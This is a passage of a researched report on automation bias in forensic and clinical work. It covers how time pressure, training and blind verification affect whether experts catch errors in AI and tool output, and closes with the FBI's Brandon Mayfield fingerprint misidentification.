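Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The researchers had first calculated that participants needed at least about seven seconds to enter an answer, but people in a pilot test found that too short. The researchers then chose ten seconds, the fastest pilot participant's average time per image. The screen blurred the image and the AI's figure after three-quarters of the time had passed. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended, so the deadline limited their viewing time more strictly than their thinking time.

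Participants were more accurate overall with the AI. Without a countdown, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. With a countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because everyone worked without the AI first. The countdown had no statistically significant effect across the whole experiment. Rosbach and colleagues found an effect when they looked only at the unaided estimates, but it barely reached significance in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.045).

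### How often wrong advice overturned a right answer

The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells, the level required for one kind of DNA sequencing, as the true figure. They measured automation bias by counting the cases in which a participant was right without AI, then saw an AI figure on the wrong side and changed to an estimate on that side.

This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%. In another 29, correct advice led a participant to change a wrong answer to a right one. On this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the average error. Both can be true because a small change that crosses the threshold counts as a new mistake, while a large improvement that does not cross it is not counted.

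The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including many in which the AI was right or the participant was wrong from the start. The share of correct first judgements that wrong advice overturned must therefore be higher. The researchers do not report how many times a participant was initially right and the AI wrong. If the AI was wrong on 5 of the 20 images and participants were initially right on 80% of those, wrong advice could have overturned 112 correct judgements, and the 38 it did overturn would be about a third of them.

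Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without advice. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day may well estimate 23% two weeks later. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without advice, so it cannot show how many people would have crossed the threshold anyway.

Participants gave up a right answer equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But with numbers this small, the countdown could have nearly doubled or nearly halved the true rate and still produced this result by chance. To detect a rise from 7% to 10% reliably, researchers would need roughly 1,200 estimates in each condition, more than four times as many as they had.

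Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. In the 38 cases, the final estimate was off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the errors varied so much from case to case that a gap of eight points between two groups of 19 could easily be due to chance.

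### How much weight the advice received

There is better evidence that participants gave the AI's figure more weight when they were hurrying. The researchers calculated a reliance score for each image:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|).

A score of 0 means the participant kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. A participant who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and then answered 30% would score 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. The average score rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference.

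The score is flawed because it counts movement in either direction. A participant who went from 20% down to 10% after the AI suggested 40% would score 0.25 despite moving away from the advice. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent from one occasion to the next, so the score could rise even if nobody relied more on the AI.

*Stuck on Suggestions* also used a regression that takes account of direction, modelling the final estimate as a weighted combination of the participant's first estimate and the AI's figure. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the first estimate's fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Inconsistent first estimates could produce some of this shift as well, since a regression gives less weight to a noisy measurement. The two results together still most naturally suggest a modest increase in reliance, as an evidence-accumulation model would predict. The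 researchers prefer a workload explanation, in which participants rely on the AI to save mental effort. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not record which parts of the image, or which of the AI's markings, participants checked.

### When the AI repeats the person's own mistake

An AI can also do harm by agreeing with someone who is already wrong, which the companion paper calls false confirmation. The 7% figure excludes these cases because it covers only people who started with a right answer.

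Rosbach and colleagues looked at cases in which the participant's first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. The further the AI's figure was from the first estimate, the further the final estimate was from the AI's figure. For every 10 points between the first estimate and the AI's figure, the final estimate was about 6.5 points from the AI's figure without the countdown and 5.6 points with it. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias but concluded that it had weakened the bias. They suggest that people with more time may fall back on ingrained ways of thinking, or that under pressure a general reliance on the AI outweighs the preference for advice that agrees with them.

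Simple algebra favours the explanation based on reliance. If a participant gives the AI a fixed weight *w*, whether or not it agrees with them, then

final − AI = (1 − *w*) × (first − AI).

A slope of 0.65 corresponds to a weight of 0.35 on the AI, and a slope of 0.56 to a weight of 0.44. So the apparent drop in confirmation bias could be the same increase in reliance on the AI, measured another way.

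Because a fixed weight could produce the overall pattern, the researchers ran another test. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer when it was within 15 points of a participant's mistaken estimate, and 0.43 when it was further away. Participants were also more confident when the AI was close (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24), although their answers were wrong in both groups. This is reasonable evidence of confirmation bias, but the test did not compare hurried with unhurried estimates.

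### Experiments with other results

Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants used an AI to predict how well students would do. They disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study that also found greater dependence on automation under time pressure, but a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey found less dependence.

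*The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), an honours thesis from the University of Adelaide, used a task closer to forensic work, but its participants were 56 psychology students. They saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. They changed their answers on 8.2% of the two-second pairs, 6.7% of the five-second pairs and 7.1% of the ten-second pairs, but these differences were not statistically significant.

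The students' confidence was easier to change. When the system was wrong, students moved toward its answer in 43% of the cases they had marked "definitely", at least by becoming less confident in their own. The time limits did not noticeably change this. They may have been too mild, since the students' accuracy did not fall significantly even at two seconds.

The timing of people's own answers may explain some of the disagreement. The students in Adelaide gave theirs just before they saw the system's. The pathologists had given theirs two weeks earlier and probably remembered few of them, so they saw the AI's figure before they had formed a fresh opinion. If hurried people stick with whichever answer they have first, the students would keep their own and the pathologists would drift toward the AI's. This idea fits a study by Ask and Granhag, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, in which criminal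 investigators under time pressure relied more on what they already believed and less on outside information. However, a study of software testers found no significant effect of this kind.

This explanation is speculative, but it matters for forensic work because examiners usually see the tool's output first. Their situation is therefore more like the pathologists' than the students'.

### From pathology to a forensic laboratory

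The pathology experiment is a better guide to forensic work than most studies of automation bias because its participants were experienced professionals making a visual judgement that has no exact rule and on which competent colleagues often disagree. They are used to answering for these judgements, and other people act on them. The pathologists were generally reluctant to follow advice that conflicted with their own estimate, even when the advice was right. Lay volunteers seem much easier to sway. In an experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, 81 members of the public chose a diagnosis from a list of symptoms and changed it in 45.7% of trials when an AI contradicted them.

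The AI was wrong much more often than a good forensic tool would be on clear material. An examiner whose system has ranked the right finger first hundreds of times has more reason to stop checking than a pathologist who keeps seeing odd figures. If the workload account is right, the experiment may understate how readily a hurried examiner accepts a reliable tool's rare errors.

The experiment also tested only commission errors. Each participant had one image and one figure to judge, with no further candidates to compare and no files to open. In forensic work, an examiner short of time might skip a second AFIS search or leave an unsupported app unexamined. The experiment could not measure such omissions because it required an answer for every image, so it is less useful for digital forensics than for comparing fingerprints or faces.

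Forensic deadlines also differ from a countdown, because examiners work to a date or a pile of cases and can decide which ones to hurry. The researchers point out that pathologists normally face this kind of time pressure too, and that a countdown may not reproduce it. Pressure spread over many items may do more harm than a limit on each. The Adelaide thesis cites a face-matching study by Wirth and Carbon in which a total time for a whole set of comparisons reduced accuracy more than strict limits on individual pairs. Fysh and Bindemann (2017) also let people divide a block's total time among its face pairs, and time pressure affected performance in both experiments. Neither study gave participants machine advice, so the effect of a backlog on reliance on such advice remains untested.

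The pathologists had to enter a percentage, but a forensic examiner with a poor print and little time can call the comparison inconclusive. That may prevent some commission errors but lead to more missed matches. Some examiners will be less willing than others to call a comparison inconclusive. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* reports that analysts with a greater need for closure, or wish for a definite answer, made more identifications. The study measured need for closure as a personality trait, but a deadline could plausibly have a similar effect.

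Unlike the pathologists, examiners often have to justify their conclusions in writing. Having to point to specific features may make a hurried examiner look again, but it may also lead the examiner to rationalize a decision already made. Thompson and Tangen doubt that fingerprint experts can accurately report why they think two prints match, because much of their skill is rapid recognition rather than deliberate reasoning.

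The prospect of cross-examination could also make examiners more careful than volunteers in an online study, who knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake. This effect is probably weakest in routine cases, where an examiner may have twenty prints to finish by Friday and a challenge in court may be a year away, if it comes at all.

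## What training lets an examiner check

Extra time helps only an examiner who knows what to check. The examiner needs to know how to operate the tool, how the underlying evidence works, and when the tool is likely to be wrong. An examiner can learn to operate a tool in a few days and still know little about the evidence or the tool's failures.

In *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* (2022), Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues gave volunteers a copy of a Windows computer's disk. In one test question, they asked whether the disk held any documents from a Korean word processor and, if so, when the latest one was last modified. Of 102 participants, 31 answered correctly, 56 answered wrongly and 15 skipped the question.

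Forensic tools recognise many types of file by characteristic bytes, called a signature. This computer had a Linux component that included a list of signatures, which Linux uses for the same purpose. One was the signature of a Korean document. Most commercial tools find that signature and report the list itself as a Korean document.

An examiner who knows only how to operate the tool can filter for Korean documents, get a result with a date, and report it. If a lawyer asks whether the file is really a document, the examiner can run the search again, but it will produce the same result. An examiner who understands file signatures can open the file and see what it is. One who also knows that tools misidentify files this way has a reason to open it, especially as it is called "magic.mgc" and sits deep inside a Linux folder.

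### The dispute over push-button forensics

Digital examiners have argued for about twenty years over how much of this knowledge they still need. In 2009 the software company AccessData announced that digital investigations were "no longer the exclusive domain of highly trained experts". Many experts took the announcement as a warning. In *Challenges with Automation in Digital Forensic Investigations*, James and Gladyshev (2013) describe two main complaints about what critics call push-button forensics: examiners who rely on it lose their expertise, and their examinations become less thorough.

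Eoghan Casey wrote in 2006 that inexperienced people who don't critically review a tool's results will misinterpret or miss evidence. Ianuzzi feared that automation would "dumb down the profession". David Kovar thought inexperienced staff could use automated tools safely under sound business practices, but other practitioners replied that anyone using a tool had to understand the science behind it. They also questioned whether courts should admit results from a technician who did not.

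James and Gladyshev's best reply is that the critics overestimate how much expertise examiners have to lose. They cite a survey of digital investigators in Michigan, published in 2010, in which 30% received no training in a typical year and another 45% received five days or less. A tool built on expert knowledge may find evidence that someone with so little training would miss by hand. These figures are old, but it is still right to compare a tool with the person who would otherwise have done the work, even if a skilled examiner with plenty of time could do better than the tool.

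They propose that officers at the scene use standardised, automated tools to decide which devices need a full examination. Experts would design and validate the tools, and spend their time on devices that need expert knowledge. On this view, automation does harm when it lets an expert do the whole job by pressing a button.

Gladyshev had helped study this kind of triage in a British high-tech crime unit. For simple tasks, such as finding images of child abuse, automated triage took a fraction of the time of a manual examination and gave comparable results. In more complicated cases it was less reliable and often missed potential evidence. The division of labour therefore works only if someone at the scene can recognise a complicated case before an expert has seen the device.

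The plan also depends on how experts use the time it saves. James and Gladyshev hope they will use some of it to study, but also observe that backlogs push investigators to work faster and leave less time for learning. Unless managers reserve the saved hours for study, they may be used to take on more cases.

Some managers apparently see little need for training. Justin Tolman, a former computer forensic specialist at Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation, says in Exterro's *Is the Push-Button Forensic Reckoning Coming?* that he and his fellow examiners asked several times for training in Cellebrite's phone software. By his account, their superiors refused, saying, "You are already using the software and have testified in court just fine."

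Tolman now works for Exterro, which sells forensic software, and one former examiner's testimony can't show how often managers refuse training. The reasoning for refusing it is familiar but flawed, because a case can close and an examiner can testify without difficulty even if the tool misread the evidence and nobody noticed.

Tolman thinks push-button tools help newer examiners work effectively but become a problem when training stops, because early success lets people grow comfortable at that level. He says he can tell which users lack general forensic training from the support requests they send to their software vendor.

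### NIST's test of digital examiners

The Korean document question came from the first test of its kind for digital examiners. NIST invited anyone who did digital forensics as part of their job to take part, first in a conference presentation in February 2020, then by press release and email that June. Participants reported their own training and experience. NIST checked that their email addresses were consistent with their answers but could not confirm that everyone was a working examiner.

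Participants could examine a Samsung phone from an invented murder case, a Windows computer from an invented theft of intellectual property, or both. Each case had 24 multiple-choice questions, which NIST expected to take about two hours. Participants chose their own tools and methods and could skip a question without penalty. The percentages below come from adding up the results NIST gives for each question.

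| | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| People who registered | 394 | 450 |
| People who returned answers | 77 | 102 |
| Average score out of 24 | 19.0 | 18.5 |
| Lowest and highest scores | 10 and 23 | 12 and 23 |
| Correct answers | 79% | 77% |
| Wrong answers | 14% | 14% |
| Skipped questions | 7% | 9% |

Participants did very well on basic questions. All 77 on the phone test identified the person the user was discussing an illegal trade with, and all 102 on the computer test found the version of Windows. Guttman and colleagues reasonably infer that examiners correctly perform basic operations, such as finding messages and call logs.

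The harder questions reveal more about reliance on tools. For one, participants had to count the Wi-Fi access points the phone had logged, "regardless of how many were parsed by your tool(s)". Despite this warning not to rely on the tool's count, 48 of the 77 got it wrong and only two skipped it. On the computer test, 81 of 102 gave the wrong number of times a program had been "in focus", meaning in the active window. Guttman and colleagues suggest that tools' different names for this count may have confused people.

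Participants gave more wrong answers than they skipped questions on both tests, even though they could skip without penalty. Some may have guessed or misread a question. Others presumably believed their wrong answers. That is more worrying in casework, because an examiner who feels sure has no reason to ask a colleague or look further.

Training and experience made little visible difference to scores. Guttman and colleagues write that certification was the only attribute associated with better scores, but it is hard to see why they single it out. People certified by a professional association or agency averaged only 0.3 of a question above the overall average on the phone test and 0.6 above it on the computer test. On the phone test, people with more than ten years' experience averaged 0.8 above, and those who had last testified more than a year earlier averaged 1.5 above.

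The study also had little chance of detecting a benefit from certification, because all but about six people on the phone test and four on the computer test were certified. Participants reported how much training they had received in the past five years, but NIST does not break down scores by hours of training. It warns that the samples were too small to support meaningful conclusions about what makes an examiner better.

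A volunteer sample can't provide an error rate for the profession either, and NIST did not set out to calculate one. About four in five people who registered never returned answers. Some laboratories refused permission to take part, and others had more work than usual during the pandemic. But if people gave up because they found the questions difficult, the scores make examiners look better than they are. The scores may also make examiners look worse, because NIST considered the cases harder than most real ones and some low scorers may not have been examiners. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

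Even with a representative sample, a link between training and scores would not prove that training caused the higher scores. An examiner who enjoys the technical side of the work may seek out courses and would probably have scored well without them. The questions also told participants what to look for, whereas in a real case an examiner may have to notice a suspicious Korean document unprompted.

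### Face searches without required training

Many U.S. federal staff have run face searches without being required to train. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) covers seven law enforcement agencies that used commercial or nonprofit search services between October 2019 and March 2022. All seven began using these services without requiring training. The six with available data ran about 63,000 searches, roughly 60,000 of them while training was not required.

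Some staff could take optional courses, so untrained people may not have run all 60,000 searches. But at the FBI, only 10 of the 196 people who had accessed one service had completed face recognition training. At three other agencies, headquarters did not know that staff were running searches, because the staff were using free trial accounts. GAO counted searches and training records but not mistakes, so its findings can't show how many wrong leads resulted.

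Of the available courses, the FBI's seems to have covered the evidence itself in the most depth. This optional 24-hour course taught staff to compare ears, eyes and mouths and to allow for ageing. Homeland Security Investigations, part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), required three and a half hours on policy and the technology's limits, and one hour on how to use the search service Clearview AI. The Marshals Service required about four hours of training from Clearview, including practice in interpreting results.

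The Marshals Service also cut its active accounts from 103 to three. That may have helped at least as much as the course, because an agency can more easily train three people well and give them regular practice.

Longer courses may not make searches more accurate. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes the evidence on whether training can meaningfully improve face matching as unclear. Even if a course does not help examiners tell two similar faces apart, it may still teach them to reject an unsuitable photograph, or to treat a candidate as a lead instead of an identification.

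Agencies have tightened their rules since 2023. The FBI adopted a training requirement in December 2023. In June 2024, Homeland Security Investigations began giving Clearview accounts only to trained staff and reviewing the accounts annually. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire and created a required online course for staff who plan to use any such service. GAO has closed all its recommendations on training, and the three that remain open concern privacy.

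The wider policy of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is harder to establish. In February 2025, DHS removed its 2023 directive on face recognition from its website. According to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*, DHS said this was not a change in policy, but the removal left outsiders unsure what training the department required. Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* reports that DHS could not confirm to a federal oversight board that the directive still applied. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that DHS rescinded the directive.

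ICE agents have begun scanning people's faces during street encounters with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that ICE was using the app before finishing an impact assessment or a plan for monitoring harms. It is unclear what training the agents receive. DHS AI Explorer, a third-party copy of the department's inventory of AI systems, has an entry for operator training, but it only repeats the entry on monitoring.

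### Whether training reduces automation bias

Learning that a tool makes mistakes may not lead people to check it as carefully as agencies often hope. According to NEJM Clinician's account of a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented patient cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

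So 20 hours of training did not make the physicians immune to wrong advice. The trial can't show whether the training helped, however, because everyone had taken the course. To find out, researchers would also need untrained physicians who received right and wrong advice. They could then calculate

benefit of training = (*U*right − *U*wrong) − (*T*right − *T*wrong),

where *U* is the average score of untrained physicians and *T* that of trained ones. Suppose untrained physicians score 80 with right advice and 60 with wrong advice, while trained physicians score 82 and 72. Wrong advice costs the untrained group 20 points and the trained group 10, so training has halved the loss. The trial measured only the loss among trained physicians.

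The study also compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. Part of the gap may therefore come from the correct advice improving one group's performance. A physician who ignored the AI completely would not be showing automation bias, but would still do worse than a colleague helped by a correct suggestion.

Long experience seems to protect better than a short course, though not nearly well enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

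| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to answer correctly despite a wrong suggestion, but they still failed more than half the time. When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. A laboratory that judged its examiners on cases where the tool was correct could easily conclude that experience made no difference.

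The figures may not apply directly to forensic work, because the AI was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the later cases, an error rate few laboratories would tolerate in a tool they used every day. A smaller simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that training level had a much stronger effect among 20 radiology residents, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If junior residents showed automation bias in half their decisions, that ratio would imply about 8% for senior residents. But the residents read written case descriptions instead of images, and a sample of 20 is too small to estimate the effect precisely.

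Knowledge of the evidence may help more than a general warning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. An examiner who can decode a database record quickly can check the result more easily than one who must first learn the format.

Suppose one line in 50 of a phone report is wrong. An examiner who doesn't know the format needs an hour to check a line and recognises half the errors in the lines they check, while one who knows it needs five minutes and recognises 90%. In six hours, the first can check six lines and will find 0.06 errors on average, while the second can check 72 lines and will find about 1.3. Warning the first examiner that tools make mistakes may encourage more checking, but it doesn't make the checks faster or more accurate.

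This argument depends on the invented numbers, and no published experiment appears to have compared a general warning with technical training among forensic examiners.

### Skills that beginners may never learn

If experience gives examiners some protection, automation could weaken that protection by taking away the work that builds experience. Established examiners may lose skills they no longer use, and beginners may never learn them. Critics of push-button forensics have predicted both effects, but no published study appears to have measured either among forensic examiners.

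The nearest measurements come from other fields. James and Gladyshev cite studies of short, intensive courses in which people learned enough to earn a certificate but had lost most of the new knowledge six months later. One of the studies attributed the loss to a lack of practice with critical feedback. Automation did not cause that loss, but it could deprive examiners of the same kind of practice. An examiner may learn on a course to decode a timestamp, never do it at work because the tool always does, and still hold the certificate when a timestamp is disputed in court.

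The forensic claims are predictions, but at least one medical study has measured a decline in performance after doctors began working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect bowel growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

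Much of the concern about medical trainees is also still prediction. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns, based on opinion pieces and surveys, that fluent answers may encourage trainees to accept a diagnosis too early. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports that there is limited research on automation bias among students who have not yet begun clinical training.

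This is hard to measure in beginners because they have no earlier skill to compare against. Researchers could randomly assign new digital examiners to two courses of equal length, one that starts with decoding records by hand and one that uses automated tools throughout. Six months later, both groups could examine the same phone with a tool that contains a few planted errors. Researchers would need to record which errors each person found and which source records they opened, since a beginner might suspect a result but not know how to check it.

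Not every manual skill is worth preserving. Nobody needs to compare thousands of file codes by hand, and Exterro argues that much of the useful evidence on phones is now in fairly simple formats. Tolman recalls a supervisor who said examiners should understand the data well enough to work a case with a notepad and a program that displays raw bytes, even though the supervisor didn't want them to work that way.

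Trainees can probably learn to decode records by hand best on simple cases, where they can decode a few, compare their results with the tool's, and find out what caused any difference. James and Gladyshev's plan would keep many of those cases out of the laboratory, so a trainee might first try working by hand on a phone that the software had already failed to process.

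## How second checks catch or repeat a tool's error

A colleague who examines the same evidence may notice a tool's mistake that the first examiner lacked the time or knowledge to catch. How much this second check helps depends largely on whether the colleague already knows the first examiner's conclusion.

Suppose a tool returns 10,000 findings and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. The first examiner catches 80% of the errors and leaves 40. If a second examiner checks the findings independently and also catches 80% of the errors, 8 are left. If the second examiner just follows the first, all 40 remain, and both examiners have signed off on them.

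More generally, if *r* is the chance that the second examiner misses an error the first one missed, then

errors left = 200 × 0.2 × *r*.

A second examiner who works independently has an *r* of 0.2, and one who always follows the first examiner has an *r* of 1. An examiner who follows the first half the time and checks independently the other half has an *r* of 0.6, which leaves 24 errors.

Two examiners who work independently can still miss the same error, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 150 of the 200 errors are easy, so that any examiner catches 95% of them, and 50 are hard, so that any examiner catches 35%. One examiner still catches 80% overall and leaves 40. On average, 32.5 of those 40 are hard, and a second examiner will miss most of them too. After two independent checks, about 21 errors remain, instead of the 8 that would remain if all the errors were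 equally hard to see.

### What independent examiners catch

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested 169 practising fingerprint examiners. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The researchers chose difficult pairs from different people by searching an FBI database covering 58 million people. The examiners did not verify one another's work, but an average of 23 saw each pair, so the researchers could work out what a blind second examiner would probably have concluded.

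In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, five examiners made six wrong identifications. No two examiners made the same error, so a blind check by any other examiner in the study would have exposed it. On five of the six pairs, a large majority of examiners correctly excluded the finger, and on the sixth most called the comparison inconclusive.

Six errors are a small basis for a policy. If those pairs had the average number of examiners, about 130 other opinions did not repeat the mistakes, which is compatible with a true repetition rate of up to roughly 2%. The rate would be much higher for a very deceptive close non-match. If a pair fools 16% of examiners, it will also fool a blind verifier 16% of the time. A blind verifier would still be far more reliable than one who follows the first examiner.

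Examiners repeated one another's wrong exclusions more often. They excluded the correct finger in 7.5% of comparisons of matching prints, and 85% of them did so at least once. The rate was 5.3% across all matching pairs, including those with a latent print they judged useless. If these errors had fallen at random, two examiners would both have excluded the correct finger about 0.3% of the time. The researchers estimated the actual rate at 0.85%, nearly three times as high, because certain distorted prints misled many examiners. A blind second examiner would repeat about one wrong exclusion in six.

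Later studies found similar figures. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reported 19%, and *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* reported 15%. The 2012 study also gave 72 examiners some of their own earlier comparisons about seven months later, without telling them. The examiners repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions, so a colleague is a better check than a second look by the same person.

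Laboratories mostly verify identifications, even though wrong identifications are rarer than wrong exclusions. The American guidelines that Ulery and colleagues cite required a second examiner for every identification but left verification of exclusions optional. There is good reason to focus on identifications, because a wrong one can send an innocent person to prison. Verifying exclusions would also add a lot of work, since an examiner who rejects all ten candidates on an AFIS list has made ten exclusions. As a result, when an examiner overlooks the right person on the list, usually no second examiner checks the decision.

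Verifying only identifications also makes a blind check difficult, because verifiers know the first examiner's answer as soon as the file arrives. Ulery and colleagues point out that laboratories can avoid this by giving verifiers a mixture of conclusions.

### Verifiers who know the first answer

Knowing an earlier conclusion influences fingerprint examiners, though not always toward agreement. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, asked 43 experts to judge the same six pairs of prints. Sixteen received a worksheet attributed to an internationally known expert, with a copy of an official report of the expert's conclusions. Twelve received a worksheet attributed to an ordinary trained examiner. The other 15 saw only the prints. The researchers also tested 86 medical students under the same three conditions.

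The worksheets influenced both experts and students, but the students more strongly. Experts who had seen a worksheet made four errors in 168 judgements, while students in the same conditions made 46. The experts also leaned away from declaring an identification. They may have suspected a trap, or become more careful because they could see someone else's conclusion. In casework, such caution would prevent some wrong identifications but also cause examiners to miss some correct ones.

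Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, found something similar with 109 examiners. Their first round of comparisons produced 42 wrong identifications, many of which looked like clerical slips. The researchers sent 17 of these to 14 other examiners for verification, and none agreed with the error. They sent the rest to examiners who saw two earlier conclusions before giving their own, and at least one of these examiners repeated an error.

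Examiners also confirmed correct identifications less often after seeing two conclusions (73.0%) than in ordinary verification (94.2%). The two conditions used different sets of prints, however, so harder prints may explain the gap.

The evidence from real casework is less reassuring. Scurich and Albright describe the only study of verification in firearms work, which used cases from a European laboratory. The odds of the second examiner disagreeing were five times higher when they did not know the first examiner's conclusion. For example, if blind verifiers disagreed in 10% of cases, verifiers who knew the first conclusion would disagree in about 2%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status.

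Nobody knew the true answers in those cases, so some of the extra disagreements may have been new mistakes. But the study shows that many apparent agreements depended on knowing what the first examiner thought. Disagreeing may be harder at work than in an experiment, because a verifier may have to tell a senior colleague that they are wrong, while a volunteer only has to disagree with a worksheet. Scurich and Albright also describe an examiner who made a false identification in the difficult firearms proficiency test of 2023. The colleague who verified it knew the examiner's conclusion and agreed "without any further discussion".

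### The fingerprint from Madrid

The Mayfield case had more checks than most. The main account is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Office of the Inspector General, the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog.

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of prints from the bag abroad for help. According to the review's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked features on one print and searched three databases. The search of prints from criminal arrests returned 20 candidates. Mayfield, whose prints were on file from an arrest as a teenager, was fourth.

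Green began to think that the fourth candidate matched and asked Michael Wieners, his unit chief, to look. Wieners said the comparison looked good. Green completed his examination and declared an identification. He did not compare the remaining candidates, which was usual in the unit. Several other people then looked at his work.

| Who looked | What they did |
|---|---|
| John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract | Waited for Mayfield's original inked prints, then formally verified the identification |
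| Michael Wieners | Reviewed the results and agreed, without a complete examination of his own |
| Two colleagues, informally | Noticed differences between the prints but said they lacked the time to study them |
| Another unit chief | Carried out a "peer review" that checked the report's format and contents but not the comparison |
| Spanish police laboratory | Reported a negative result on 13 April |
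| Kenneth Moses, an expert the court appointed after the arrest | Agreed with the FBI |

The two colleagues came closer than anyone else in the FBI to preventing the mistake. One was worried by the upper left part of the print, which had clear details that did not match Mayfield's. He returned the prints to Green and may have mentioned his concern in passing. Neither was the official verifier, so neither had to finish the comparison or write anything down.

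The print from the bag closely resembled Mayfield's fingerprint. The review's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* explains that Green marked 15 points of agreement between the two. FBI examiners later used ten of those points to identify the man who had left the print.

The other five points matched nothing on that man's finger. Green had apparently found them by looking at Mayfield's clear print and reading its details into the blurred one. He had marked seven points before the software gave him Mayfield's print as a candidate. Afterwards he changed the type or position of five of them to fit it better, though his original marking was right on four of those five.

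The Spanish police exposed the error by continuing to look for the print's source. When they reported their negative result in April, the FBI's fingerprint unit declared itself "absolutely confident" without first asking for their reasons. Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to explain the FBI's position. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police announced that they had identified the print as that of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield left custody the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

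The Spanish laboratory knew the FBI's conclusion and disagreed anyway. A check can therefore succeed without being blind, but someone has to act on the disagreement. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General said the FBI should have learned the full basis for the Spanish doubts and given the prints to a new examiner who had not already committed to an answer.

### Whether the verification failed

Reviewers disagreed about the FBI's own verification. A panel of seven fingerprint experts that the FBI assembled soon after the error said that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. The inspector general found too little evidence for this. Massey refused an interview and left no notes, but colleagues described him as independent, and he had waited for better prints before deciding. The inspector general also gave weight to the fact that Moses, who had no obligation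 to the FBI, reached the same conclusion.

Moses had no reason to please the FBI, so his error makes workplace pressure a less likely explanation. But he knew what the FBI had concluded, and in a later talk about his mistake, he described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error therefore cannot show that an examiner who had never heard the FBI's answer would have made the same mistake. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey biased his own review.

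Another detail in the review suggests that verification in this unit rarely stopped an identification. Disputes between an examiner and a verifier were supposed to go to a supervisor or unit chief. Wieners had become a unit chief in 2001, and his unit had completed thousands of identifications since, but he had never had to resolve a dispute. In Ulery and colleagues' 2011 test, 4.8% of decisions on matching prints stopped short of an identification that most other examiners made. At that rate, 2,000 identifications would produce about 100 disagreements. Casework prints may be easier than the test's, and colleagues may have settled some disputes privately. Even so, it is hard to explain why no dispute reached Wieners if verifiers were forming their own opinions.

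### What the search system did and did not do

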